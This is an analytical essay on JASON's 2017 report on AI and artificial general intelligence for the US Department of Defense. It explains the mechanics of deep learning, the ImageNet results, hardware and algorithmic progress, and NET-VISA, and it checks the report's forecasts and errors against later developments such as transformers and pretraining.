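# The 2017 JASON report on deep learning: why it rose and where it fell short for defense

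## The study and what it was asked

*Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* is a study of artificial intelligence (AI) that JASON, a group of independent scientists, wrote for the US Department of Defense. It appeared in January 2017, a few years into the boom in deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The group set out to explain, to readers with technical backgrounds in other fields, why deep learning had suddenly begun to work, how it might or might not lead to more general machine intelligence, and what basic research the Department should support. Its explanations and forecasts can now be checked against nearly ten years of fast progress in AI.

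### JASON and its sponsor

JASON is a self-governing body of scientists, most of them professors, who hold security clearances and spend part of each summer answering technical questions from government agencies. About twenty atomic physicists founded it in January 1960, and its own management has picked every new member since. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, took the name from the Greek myth; it is not an acronym. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) reports that physicists by then made up only half of the group's 30 to 40 members, and that biologists, computer scientists, engineers and oceanographers had joined them. Members take only questions that have a definite technical answer, and they stay out of policy.

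JASON chooses its own members, and a dispute over that right nearly ended the group in the early 2000s. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research and the source of almost half of JASON's money, told it to admit three people of DARPA's choosing. JASON refused, and DARPA ended its sponsorship. A more senior Pentagon office then took the group on. At the time of the AI study, this was the office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. That office had reason to expect blunt answers. One government sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion", and the office had cancelled an army programme for a rail gun, which fires projectiles along a pair of electrified rails, on JASON's advice.

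The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that runs research centers for the government, handles JASON's contracts, meetings and travel. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon refused to renew its sponsorship of JASON in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration kept the group going for a time, and Congress then directed the Pentagon to keep using it. The Pentagon hired MITRE to run JASON again in March 2021, according to the contract database HigherGov.

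The Assistant Secretary's office requested the AI study. Stephen Welby, then the Assistant Secretary, opened the briefings on June 27, 2016. They continued on June 28 and ended on July 6. The seventeen speakers included Peter Norvig of Google, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Stuart Russell and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, and John Launchbury, the director of a DARPA research office. JASON thanked the speakers for shaping its perspective and said they were not responsible for its conclusions. The report does not name its authors.

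JASON looked only at what the Pentagon calls "6.1" research, which is basic and unclassified. It heard nothing about systems that the military was developing or buying. It described its briefings as coming largely from the academic community, and nine of the seventeen speakers worked at universities. Seven worked for the government. Only Norvig came from a company, a small sample of industry given JASON's own finding that a growing share of leading research required a large organization with big data sets and many graphics chips. Because of these limits, JASON had to reason about military use from public facts and civilian experience, especially with self-driving cars.

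### Four questions about general intelligence

Deep learning was not what the sponsor had asked about. David Han, the Pentagon official who arranged the briefings, called his own opening talk "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence", and only one of the seventeen talks had "deep learning" in its title. The statement of work, the document that sets out what the sponsor wants from a study, has the same emphasis. Self-driving cars, robot vacuum cleaners and planetary probes, it runs, work reasonably well in narrow and orderly settings. They cope badly with the open and uncertain ones that matter most to the military. To build machines that can handle many kinds of setting, the Pentagon would need a science of general machine intelligence. Hence four questions, here in plainer words:

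1. Has the field made the breakthroughs that a machine would need to acquire knowledge in a general way, from varied sources, and to organize it for reasoning?
2. Has it made enough progress on reasoning, planning and problem-solving in large, uncertain and only partly known settings?
3. Do scientists understand human social thinking well enough to build machines that earn their users' trust, and machines that can represent their users' goals, plans and points of view?
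4. Can people trust such machines to perform correctly, and can engineers verify and validate them, that is, check that they meet their specification and do what their users need?

The question about correct performance drew on a January 2015 open letter on AI, whose signers included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. JASON answered all four questions in an appendix, mostly in a sentence or two each. It saw no elements of general intelligence in the recent progress and called the verification of AI systems immature. Its entire answer to whether there was enough scientific knowledge to engender trust was "No." But it saw "considerable potential" in machines that represent what their users want.

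JASON used the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to mean a machine that can "perform any intellectual task that a human being can", a phrase it took from Wikipedia. Ordinary AI handles particular tasks, such as recognizing a face, transcribing speech or playing the board game Go. JASON also offered a working definition of AI as whatever researchers do in computer vision, language processing, robotics and a few other sub-fields, which describes how academic research is organized more than what the machines do.

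JASON said that an AGI would also sustain long-term goals and intentions of its own. But this is separate from breadth of ability, since a machine might manage every intellectual task on request without pursuing anything for itself, and a very limited machine might stubbornly pursue one goal. JASON conflated the two, which affected its discussion of weapons. Its examples were the X-47B, an unmanned jet that can land on an aircraft carrier and refuel in the air; the Sea Hunter, a 130-foot crewless ship for tracking submarines; and the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot that asks strangers for a password and can shoot those who get it wrong. All of them act to some degree without a human operator. Yet JASON wrote that they were "not even a small step" toward autonomy in the sense of setting one's own goals, and it worried that the Pentagon's talk of "autonomous weapons" would confuse the public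 about this. That is a fair point about goals, but it does not settle how far task-specific AI might lead toward machines that can do many things.

JASON had a practical reason for putting AGI to one side. In its view AGI was a small research area with more fame than results, and the Pentagon's plans did not depend on it. Welby had briefed the group on a possible "Third Offset Strategy", a search for a technical advantage over rival powers of the kind that nuclear weapons and then precision-guided weapons had once given the United States. The plan had five elements:

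- learning systems that act on their own, for example where people react too slowly;
- joint decision-making by people and machines;
- machine help for people in operations, especially in combat;
- better cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles;
- networked autonomous weapons that can operate amid cyber and electronic warfare.

JASON held that ordinary AI research would supply technology for all of these and that none of them needed an advance in AGI. So the group wrote mainly about the technology that was making progress. The report's chapters on how deep learning works, its engineering weaknesses and the chips that run it fill 36 of the main text's 56 pages. The sponsor's four questions and their answers take up two pages at the back.

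### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program that consists of many simple units, which owe their original design to a rough model of the nerve cell. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each of them by a *weight*, and adds up the results together with one further number, the bias. In the most common design of 2017 it then passes on the total if the total is positive, and zero if it is not. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

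z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

output = max(0, z)

A unit's weights determine what it responds to. Suppose a unit receives the brightness of two neighboring points in a photo, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its weight is 1 for the left point and −1 for the right point, and its bias is 0. On a plain gray patch, where both points have brightness 0.5, the output is 0. Where a white stripe meets a black one, with 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, the output is 0.8. The unit therefore detects edges that go from light on the left to dark on the right.

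Units are arranged in *layers*. The first layer holds the raw input, which for a photo means one unit per point (or per color of each point), and every later layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. In a network that names animals, an early layer might pick out edges and a later one might combine edges into stripes. The last layer has one unit for each animal, and the output of the zebra unit is the network's score for "zebra". "Deep" means only that there are many layers in between. The extra layers are useful only because of the rule that turns negative totals into zero. Without it, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

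JASON wrote that modern networks had tens to hundreds of layers and "often billions" of weights and biases. "Billions" is too high for the networks the group went on to describe. The leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2015 in its table had between 7 million and 140 million parameters.

The network's weights start out random, and *training* adjusts them using *labeled examples*, which are inputs paired with the right answers. JASON gives the example of animal pictures, each labeled with the animal's name. The training program feeds in a picture, compares the network's output with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

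A single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the zebra unit have one input, 0.6, and one weight, 0.5, with no bias. Its output is then 0.3. The picture does show a zebra, so the label calls for an output of 1, and the unit has fallen short by 0.7. A common measure of error is half the square of that gap, here 0.245. To reduce it, the program changes the weight by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × gap × input

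The learning rate is a small number that the developer picks to keep each step short. At 0.1 the change is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The weight rises to 0.542, the output rises to about 0.325, and the error falls to about 0.228. One step achieves very little, so a real training run goes through perhaps a million pictures many times, adjusting millions of weights at each step. Most weights are in earlier layers and affect the output only through the layers that follow, so the program uses back-propagation to work out how much each of them contributed to the error. The JASON report covers this method in a separate appendix.

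Developers want a network that can identify animals in new pictures, so they keep some of the labeled pictures out of training and test the finished network on those. A network with too many weights for the number of examples can score well on the training pictures and badly on the others because it has in effect memorized the training pictures. Large networks of this kind therefore need large collections of labeled data.

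JASON called the impact of deep learning on several branches of AI "nothing short of revolutionary" and credited fast graphics chips and large labeled data sets. But it found deep learning weak on what it called the "ilities", engineering qualities such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. It concluded that deep learning was "not the only or final answer" and would more likely become a building block in larger systems.

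## Why deep learning succeeded after 2010

Neural networks were an old idea by 2010. JASON traced deep networks to a 1965 book by Aleksei Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, and back-propagation to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. The US Post Office had used a neural network to read handwritten digits since the 1990s. Yet deep networks did not become the usual choice for hard problems until after 2010. JASON attributed the delay to a lack of large sets of labeled data and of hardware fast enough to train on them. Both mattered, but researchers had also improved the algorithms in the meantime. JASON described some of these improvements without counting them as a cause, and it made several errors in its history of the period.

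### The ImageNet contest

The most important labeled data were the photos in ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that by August 2014 ImageNet contained 14.2 million photos in 21,841 categories, with labels that people had checked by hand. Starting in 2010, a yearly contest used part of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photos. The leading contest before it had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 photos. A program in the ImageNet contest gets five guesses for each new photo, and its error rate is the share of photos for which all five are wrong.

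| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, Microsoft | 3.57% |

AlexNet was the first deep network to win the ImageNet competition, and its makers had trained it on GPUs. All the teams in 2012 had the same photos, so data alone were not enough. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used older methods and got 26.2% of the photos wrong, slightly more than the 2011 winner. By 2013 nearly every team had switched to deep networks.

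The ImageNet contest suited deep learning, however. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that it also led researchers to start comparing methods using large data sets and a great deal of computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. Other methods can often do better when data are scarce.

JASON wrote that ImageNet was available by 2005, but its makers published it in 2009, three years before AlexNet. The data and the fast chips therefore arrived at nearly the same time. If the photos had been available since 2005, slow hardware would look like the main obstacle.

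JASON also wrote that the error rate for "image captioning" fell from 25% to about 3% between 2011 and 2015, compared with about 5% for people. Those numbers come from the ImageNet contest, where the task was to name the object in a photo. Captioning means writing a sentence about a picture, which is much harder than picking one name out of 1,000 with five tries. JASON repeated the mistake in a figure showing computer-written captions, where it told readers that computers could caption more than 95% of images as well as in the figure's best examples, a claim the contest results do not support.

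Russakovsky and colleagues based the 5% human error rate on one annotator, who practiced on 500 photos and then mislabeled 5.1% of another 1,500. A second annotator, who had practiced on only 100, got 12.0% wrong. The contest included more than 120 breeds of dog, and 37% of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar animals. Another 24% came from not knowing that a category was on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none of the first annotator's errors, and 13% involved photos with color filters. A program with an error rate below 5.1% had therefore beaten one trained person on this test, which does not show that it could see better than people in general.

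JASON also wrongly listed VGG, a network from the University of Oxford, as the 2013 winner. VGG came second in 2014, with an error rate of 7.3%. JASON noted that GoogLeNet did better than VGG with a twentieth of the parameters, and took this as a sign that newer networks were getting better results with fewer parameters. But the two networks competed in the same year. GoogLeNet is the only evidence for the trend, because the next winner, ResNet, had about 60 million parameters, as many as AlexNet.

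### Back-propagation and graphics chips

Deep learning had also lacked suitable hardware. Graphics chips, designed to draw pictures on a screen, turned out to suit neural networks well because back-propagation needs only one pass forward through the network and one pass back for each example.

In the equations below, the superscript l is a layer's number and L is the number of the last layer; neither is a power. W is the table of weights leading into a layer, including biases, a is the list of the layer's outputs, and f is the function each unit applies to its total.

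1. Start from the input and compute each layer in turn: zˡ = Wˡ aˡ⁻¹, then aˡ = f(zˡ).
2. Compare the final output with the right answer y. The error is half the sum of the squared gaps: E = ½ Σ (y − aᴸ)².
3. Compute an error signal for each unit in the last layer: εᴸ = f′(zᴸ) × (aᴸ − y). Here f′ is the slope of f, or how far the output moves when the total moves a little.
4. Carry the signal back one layer at a time: εˡ = f′(zˡ) × (Wˡ⁺¹)ᵀ εˡ⁺¹. The ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns, so that each error returns along the connections that helped to cause it.
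5. Change the weights: δWˡ = −η εˡ (aˡ⁻¹)ᵀ, where η is the learning rate.

Suppose another unit feeds into the zebra unit from the earlier example. The input is 1 and the first weight is 0.6, so the first unit passes on 0.6. The zebra unit multiplies this by its weight of 0.5 and again outputs 0.3 when the answer should be 1. Both totals are positive, so both slopes are 1. The zebra unit's error signal is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and at a learning rate of 0.1 its weight rises by 0.042, as before. The first unit's signal is 0.5 × −0.7 = −0.35, so its weight rises by 0.1 × 0.35 × 1 = 0.035. Together, the two changes raise the output to about 0.344, compared with 0.325 when only the last weight changes. The program reused the −0.7 to calculate the −0.35, and this reuse keeps the amount of computation manageable in a network with many layers.

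Steps 1, 4 and 5 consist mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If a layer has 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each, one forward step through it takes a million multiplications, and none of them depends on another's result. A GPU can do thousands of them at once. Graphics work also consists largely of matrix operations, so chipmakers had already built suitable chips. Developers speed up the work further by sending 64 to 1,024 photos through the network together, which lets the chip fetch each weight from memory once and use it for the whole batch.

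Most of the ImageNet winners since 2012 were *convolutional* networks, which also need fewer weights. In JASON's example, each unit takes input from a patch of 5 by 5 points in a 28-by-28 image, and all 576 units in the layer share the same 25 weights and one bias. Connecting every unit to every point would take about 450,000 weights. Sharing works because an edge looks the same wherever it appears in a photo. This idea was also old, and JASON traced it to a 1980 paper by Kunihiko Fukushima.

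JASON compared how fast three machines from about 2016 could train AlexNet. Fifty passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million photos require processing 60 million photos, which takes a CPU (an ordinary processor) about a week at 100 photos per second.

| Hardware | Photos per second | Time for 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 18-core CPU | 100 | about 7 days |
| One GPU | 2,938 | 5.7 hours |
| Eight GPUs | 19,053 | 52 minutes |

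Trying ten designs one after another would take a researcher ten weeks with the CPU and less than nine hours with the eight GPUs. Eight GPUs were about 6.5 times as fast as one, fairly close to a perfect eightfold speedup.

Hardware still limited how large networks could grow. A larger network needs more data to keep it from memorizing its training examples, and JASON added that a small network cannot absorb a large data set, so the two have to grow together. Doubling both makes training take four times as long, because there are twice as many photos and each takes twice as much arithmetic. Developers in 2016 generally sized their networks to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs. To double both and still finish in two weeks, they would have needed hardware four times as fast.

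### Improvements in the algorithms

More data and faster chips would not have solved one problem with the networks of the 1980s. Step 4 multiplies the error signal by a weight and a slope at each layer it passes back through. Units at that time commonly used the sigmoid function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), whose slope is at most 0.25. With weights of 1, ten layers shrink the signal to at most 0.25¹⁰ of its original size, which is less than a millionth. The early layers then hardly learn, which is called the *vanishing gradient* problem. Large weights can cause the opposite problem. With weights of 8 and slopes of 0.25, the signal doubles at each layer and is 1,024 times as large after ten. A faster chip runs more training steps in the same time, but the early layers still learn at a very different rate from the later ones.

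Researchers found several remedies, and JASON described three of them. The rectified linear unit, which it credited to a 2010 paper, has a slope of 1 whenever its total is positive, so with weights of 1 the signal passes through ten active layers at full strength. According to Dotan and Milli, many researchers consider the switch to these units essential to the revival of deep learning. Dropout counters memorization. For each small batch of examples, the training program leaves out a random half or so of the units in the middle layers, which stops the network from relying on particular combinations of units. AlexNet used both techniques. ResNet added *residual connections*, which add a layer's input x to what the layer computes from it, F(x). The slope of x + F(x) is 1 + F′(x), so the signal has a direct way back even when F′(x) is tiny. This helped ResNet's makers train a network with 152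 layers. AlexNet had eight, although JASON counted seven. Choosing the right size for the random starting weights is another way to keep the signal from fading or exploding, and a more recent textbook, Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), has a section on it.

Better algorithms also contributed to deep learning's success. AlexNet combined new units, dropout, GPUs and a large data set, so we can't determine from its victory alone how much each contributed.

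Later researchers have measured algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a figure that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the pace as one doubling of efficiency every 16 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites two later, faster estimates. In one, the computation needed for a given ImageNet score halved every 9 months, though the figure could be anywhere from 4 to 25 months. In the other, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed halved every 8.4 months. All of these measurements start in 2012, so they don't cover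 improvements in algorithms before AlexNet.

For language models, the estimated gain by 2023 was 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where it came from by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and together the ordinary ones gave less than a tenfold gain. The biggest change was from LSTMs, the networks with a kind of memory that JASON described for language tasks, to the transformer, a design that came out later in 2017 and underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold when the target was easy to 29-fold when it was harder. The transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between network size and data accounted for 88% of the gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest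 model had only 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

The contributions of hardware and algorithms to deep learning's success may partly overlap. Some algorithms are much better than their rivals only with a lot of computing power, so a researcher in 1990 could not have discovered their advantage by experiment. This supports JASON's emphasis on GPUs, but it also means that faster chips would have achieved less without new algorithms to run on them.

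Estimates of the current pace of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The top figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the research institute MIRI, which looked at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training computation and averaged the trends using subjective weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift such estimates almost tenfold, and that most of the progress may come from better data. If so, "algorithmic progress" is partly a misnomer, and data, one of JASON's two original ingredients, has contributed more than it seems.

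### Forecasts about chips and large organizations

JASON expected little more from shrinking transistors and predicted that most future gains in speed and efficiency would come from chip architecture and leaner networks. This prediction has held up well. In 2017 Nvidia began adding circuits to its data-center GPUs that only multiply small matrices, and its later chips have kept them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, but this average does not separate the effect of architecture from that of manufacturing.

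JASON also expected GPUs to close essentially all of their gap with special-purpose chips for training, and much of it for running finished networks. GPUs remained the standard choice for training, but Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPU chips, which it first announced in 2016 as a way to run networks that were already trained. Special-purpose chips are still competitive, and the distinction has blurred because GPUs now contain special-purpose circuits.

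The hardware chapter missed how much companies would spend. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies the 1.5-fold yearly gain from better hardware by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in investment, so most of the growth in computing power has come from buying more chips. According to the same paper, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about 4-fold a year over the last decade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate at about 5-fold. Even at 4-fold, a run becomes about a million times as large in ten years. Sixteen GPUs of the kind JASON had in mind, each doing 10¹³ operations a second without a pause, would complete about 2 × 10²⁰ operations in two weeks. A run a million times that size would take them nearly 40,000 years.

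One of JASON's best forecasts was that leading research would increasingly belong to large organizations. The AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Algorithmic progress may have added to the concentration, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements bring the largest gains to those who already have the most computing power.

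Smaller groups do benefit as older abilities get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has been falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year, with about 3-fold of that due to better algorithms. A university laboratory can therefore use abilities that only the richest companies had a year or two earlier, though by then those companies have more advanced ones.

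## The need for labeled data and the forecasts built on it

Large labeled data sets helped deep learning rise, and JASON was cautious about what would follow mainly because such data were lacking. The group called this lack "perhaps the biggest obstacle" to using deep learning for a new purpose. Photos of everyday objects are easy to collect and almost anyone can label them, but a navy might have only a few recordings of a rare submarine, which only a specialist could label.

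### Why large networks need many examples

A large network tends to memorize a small training set, which researchers call *overfitting*. The same problem can occur when fitting a curve to three points. Suppose the true rule is y = x, and someone measures the points (0, 0), (1, 1.3) and (2, 2), with an error of 0.3 in the middle one. The curve y = 1.6x − 0.3x² passes through all three exactly, while the best straight line, y = x + 0.1, misses them all slightly. But the curve is flexible enough to fit the measurement error as well as the rule, so at x = 4, where the right answer is 4, it gives 1.6, while the line gives 4.1.

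AlexNet had about 50 weights for every training photo, so even ImageNet was a small dataset for it. Developers can limit overfitting with dropout or a penalty on large weights, but adding training examples is the most direct remedy. JASON therefore advised the Pentagon to save data from its operations wherever possible, to support the labeling of its own mission data, and to give researchers shared access to labeled data and GPUs. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, began with labeling drone video.

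### Substitutes for labels

In computer vision, the standard substitute for a large labeled data set was *transfer learning*. A developer trains a network on ImageNet, freezes the early layers, and retrains the last ones on a small data set for the new task. The early layers stay useful because they detect edges and textures, which occur in all sorts of photos. JASON explained that a small data set is enough because the retrained layers have far fewer weights, but in its own example, a version of the Oxford network VGG, the last three layers hold about 124 million of the 138 million weights. The large reduction comes from replacing only the final layer. To sort photos into ten kinds of vehicle, that layer needs 4,096 × 10 weights and ten biases, about 41,000 numbers in total.

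*Data augmentation* alters photos without making their labels wrong. In JASON's example, crops, mirror images, warps and changes of exposure and color turn one photo into 1,250. An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to rebuild its input from an internal code, so its early layers can train on unlabeled photos.

*Reinforcement learning* replaces labels with a score. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones raise the score. Since a good move may pay off only later, the program has to pass some of the credit back. The Atari program that JASON described, from Google DeepMind, learned to estimate the value of each move by this rule:

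value of a move = points gained now + 0.99 × value of the best next move

A move that leads to a point ten moves later is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90 points. The program received only the picture on the screen, the score and the available joystick actions. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) reports results for 49 games. The program beat earlier learning programs on 43 of them, and on 29 it got more than 75% of a professional tester's score. JASON gave the total as 43 when it wrote that the program did better than people on about half of the games. Games suit this method unusually well, because they keep score automatically and a computer can play them millions of times.

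### Bayesian models and the search for nuclear tests

JASON thought deep learning was overshadowing another promising approach, the *generative Bayesian model*. In such a model, people write down how the data might have come about, and a program works backward from the data to the likely causes. One model draws a handwritten character by choosing the number, shapes and positions of its strokes. From a single example of a new character, it infers the likely strokes and can then recognize the character in someone else's handwriting.

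*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, most of them real, and not a fictitious alphabet as JASON said. Given one example of a character and asked to find its match among 20, the model was wrong 3.3% of the time and people 4.5%. One example was enough only because the model had already learned how people make strokes from drawings of characters in 30 other alphabets, so its success had something in common with transfer learning.

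JASON's defense example was NET-VISA, a program for the international data center in Vienna that monitors the treaty banning nuclear tests. Seismic stations around the world send the center many thousands of detections a day, and as many as 90% of them are false. Software has to work out which detections came from the same earthquake or explosion. If X is a possible list of events and Y is the set of detections, NET-VISA looks for the list that maximizes

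P(X | Y) ∝ P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is the probability of those events before anyone looks at the detections, and P(Y | X) is the probability of the detections if the events happened. This formula lets the program use a station's silence as evidence, which the center's older software ignored. Suppose detections at three stations put the odds that an event is real at 4 to 1. A fourth station, which would miss a real event of that size only 10% of the time, has detected nothing. The odds then drop to 0.4 to 1, and the probability that the event is real falls from 80% to 29%.

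JASON wrote that NET-VISA would miss about 60% fewer nuclear tests than the earlier, labor-intensive human system. Arora, Russell and Sudderth reported the 60% figure in *NET-VISA* (2013), but they compared NET-VISA with the center's automatic software and counted missed seismic events of all kinds, nearly all of them natural, over seven days. That software detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests from 2006 to 2017, so there were no known misses among them for NET-VISA to prevent.

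The measured gain largely persisted in use. Two analysts began trying NET-VISA in July 2017, and the whole team adopted it in January 2018 as a second source of candidate events, after the older software's list. From July 2018 to July 2019, the older software found about 70% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, while NET-VISA found about 86%, missing 55% fewer events. The comparison is not fully independent because the analysts compiled the bulletin partly from the two programs' suggestions.

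The effect on the center's output was smaller because analysts were already catching many of the events that the software missed. In the first 1,200 days or so, the analysts' fullest list grew by 4.6%, or about seven events a day. NET-VISA was slightly weaker on events more than 300 km down, but nuclear tests take place near the surface. A more serious worry was that a model trained on past earthquakes might overlook an explosion in a quiet region. NET-VISA assigns a small probability to an event anywhere on Earth, and when the center ran it on data from 2013, it easily found that year's North Korean test.

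*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the center was still developing the program in 2025, with Stuart Russell among the contributors. Automatic lists still need a lot of correction. Experts rejected more than 58% of the automatically generated events in the test-ban data used in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026).

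JASON was right that Bayesian models would stay useful for defense problems, at least in seismology. They suit seismology because scientists know a good deal about how waves travel through the Earth and can build that knowledge into the model. Nobody could write a comparable model of everything people say and do.

### Why JASON expected little effect on general intelligence

JASON predicted that the technologies behind the AI boom might affect AGI "only modestly". It never set out the full argument in one place, but its scattered remarks suggest this reconstruction:

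1. A deep network works well only if it has a large set of labeled data.
2. The labels define one task, such as naming the object in a photo.
3. Success at that task therefore does little for other tasks, and progress stays within each domain.
4. A collection of such successes does not add up to a general ability to take on new tasks.

JASON recalled a 1997 newspaper prediction that a computer able to beat a human Go champion would show that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks, reinforcement learning and a search through possible moves, but it could only play Go.

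The second and third steps were weaker than they looked. JASON itself had explained transfer learning by saying that early layers detect features that are roughly independent of the domain. If so, training for one task can help with another, though how far this could go was an open question.

Many outsiders shared JASON's doubts, or had stronger ones. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that sentient machines might always be fiction. In Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* (2017), one AI specialist said AGI was "not even possible". Max Tegmark, a cosmologist who campaigned on the dangers of AI, agreed with JASON that an existential threat was unlikely in the near term.

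Russell was less willing to rule out a sudden advance. He had briefed JASON on "Prospects for General Intelligence", but the group recorded only the title of his talk. In an earlier essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell argued that a lack of visible progress is poor evidence that a breakthrough is far away. This is a good reason to be cautious about JASON's forecast, but not to expect the breakthrough to come from deep learning.

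Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, disagreed with the first step of the argument. In talks in 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, with learning from unlabeled data as the cake itself, learning from labels as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. At the time, no known method made unlabeled data nearly that useful.

### Learning from unlabeled text

JASON had described the key part of such a method in its section on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a memory of earlier words. It explained that developers can train these networks to predict the next word. The sentence "The guard opened the gate" gives four training examples: the network should predict "guard" after "The", "opened" after "The guard", and so on. The usual measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the right word, so the error falls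 from 1.61 to 0.69 when p rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

Next-word prediction can turn any text into training data without anyone labeling it, because the correct answer is the next word in the text. JASON noted that autoencoders need no labels but did not make this point about next-word prediction. Dai and Le had already found, in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning* (2015), that recurrent networks classified text better if they were first trained on unlabeled text. Researchers now call this first stage *self-supervised pretraining*.

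The transformer made it practical to train models to predict text on a huge scale. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* in June 2017, five months after the JASON study. When a transformer predicts text, it scores how relevant each earlier word is, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and combines information from the words in those proportions. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become shares of 0.88 and 0.12. A recurrent network has to process a passage in order, but a transformer can train on all its words at once, which suits GPUs.

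The first transformers learned to translate by training on pairs of matching sentences, a form of labeled data. In 2018 OpenAI pretrained a transformer called GPT on about 7,000 unpublished books, then used labeled examples to adapt it to particular tasks. Its successor GPT-2 (2019), trained on 8 million web pages, could attempt to translate and summarize text without that second step. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion weights and could often perform a new task from a few examples in the user's request, with no change to its weights.

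Pretraining networks to predict web text invalidated the second step of the argument about AGI. Web pages contain translations, computer programs, arithmetic and legal disputes, and a network that predicts them well has to learn something about each. One data set could therefore serve many tasks without separate labeled data for each. Pretraining also achieved much of what JASON had hoped Bayesian models would, since a pretrained network can learn a new task from very few examples.

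People still supply labels at a later stage of training. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 people to write sample answers and rank the model's answers. After this training, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Reinforcement learning has also returned. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes rewarding a pretrained model for correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without worked solutions from people at that stage.

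The leading models of 2026 still start with pretraining, and the supply of text for it has become a concern. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the stock of usable public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They expected developers to have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The Chinese company Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of that stock, although some of those tokens were generated by other models.

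Good human ratings are much harder to get than text, especially for specialist work that only an expert can judge. Problems with checkable answers are common in mathematics and programming but rare in fields such as law and management. JASON's advice to save and label military data still makes sense, because data such as sonar recordings is scarce on the public web.

### How the forecasts turned out

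The forecast about AGI was wrong. The same pretrained models now write software, analyze photos and do mathematical research. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI systems on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and animation. A project counts as a success if the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best system at first succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

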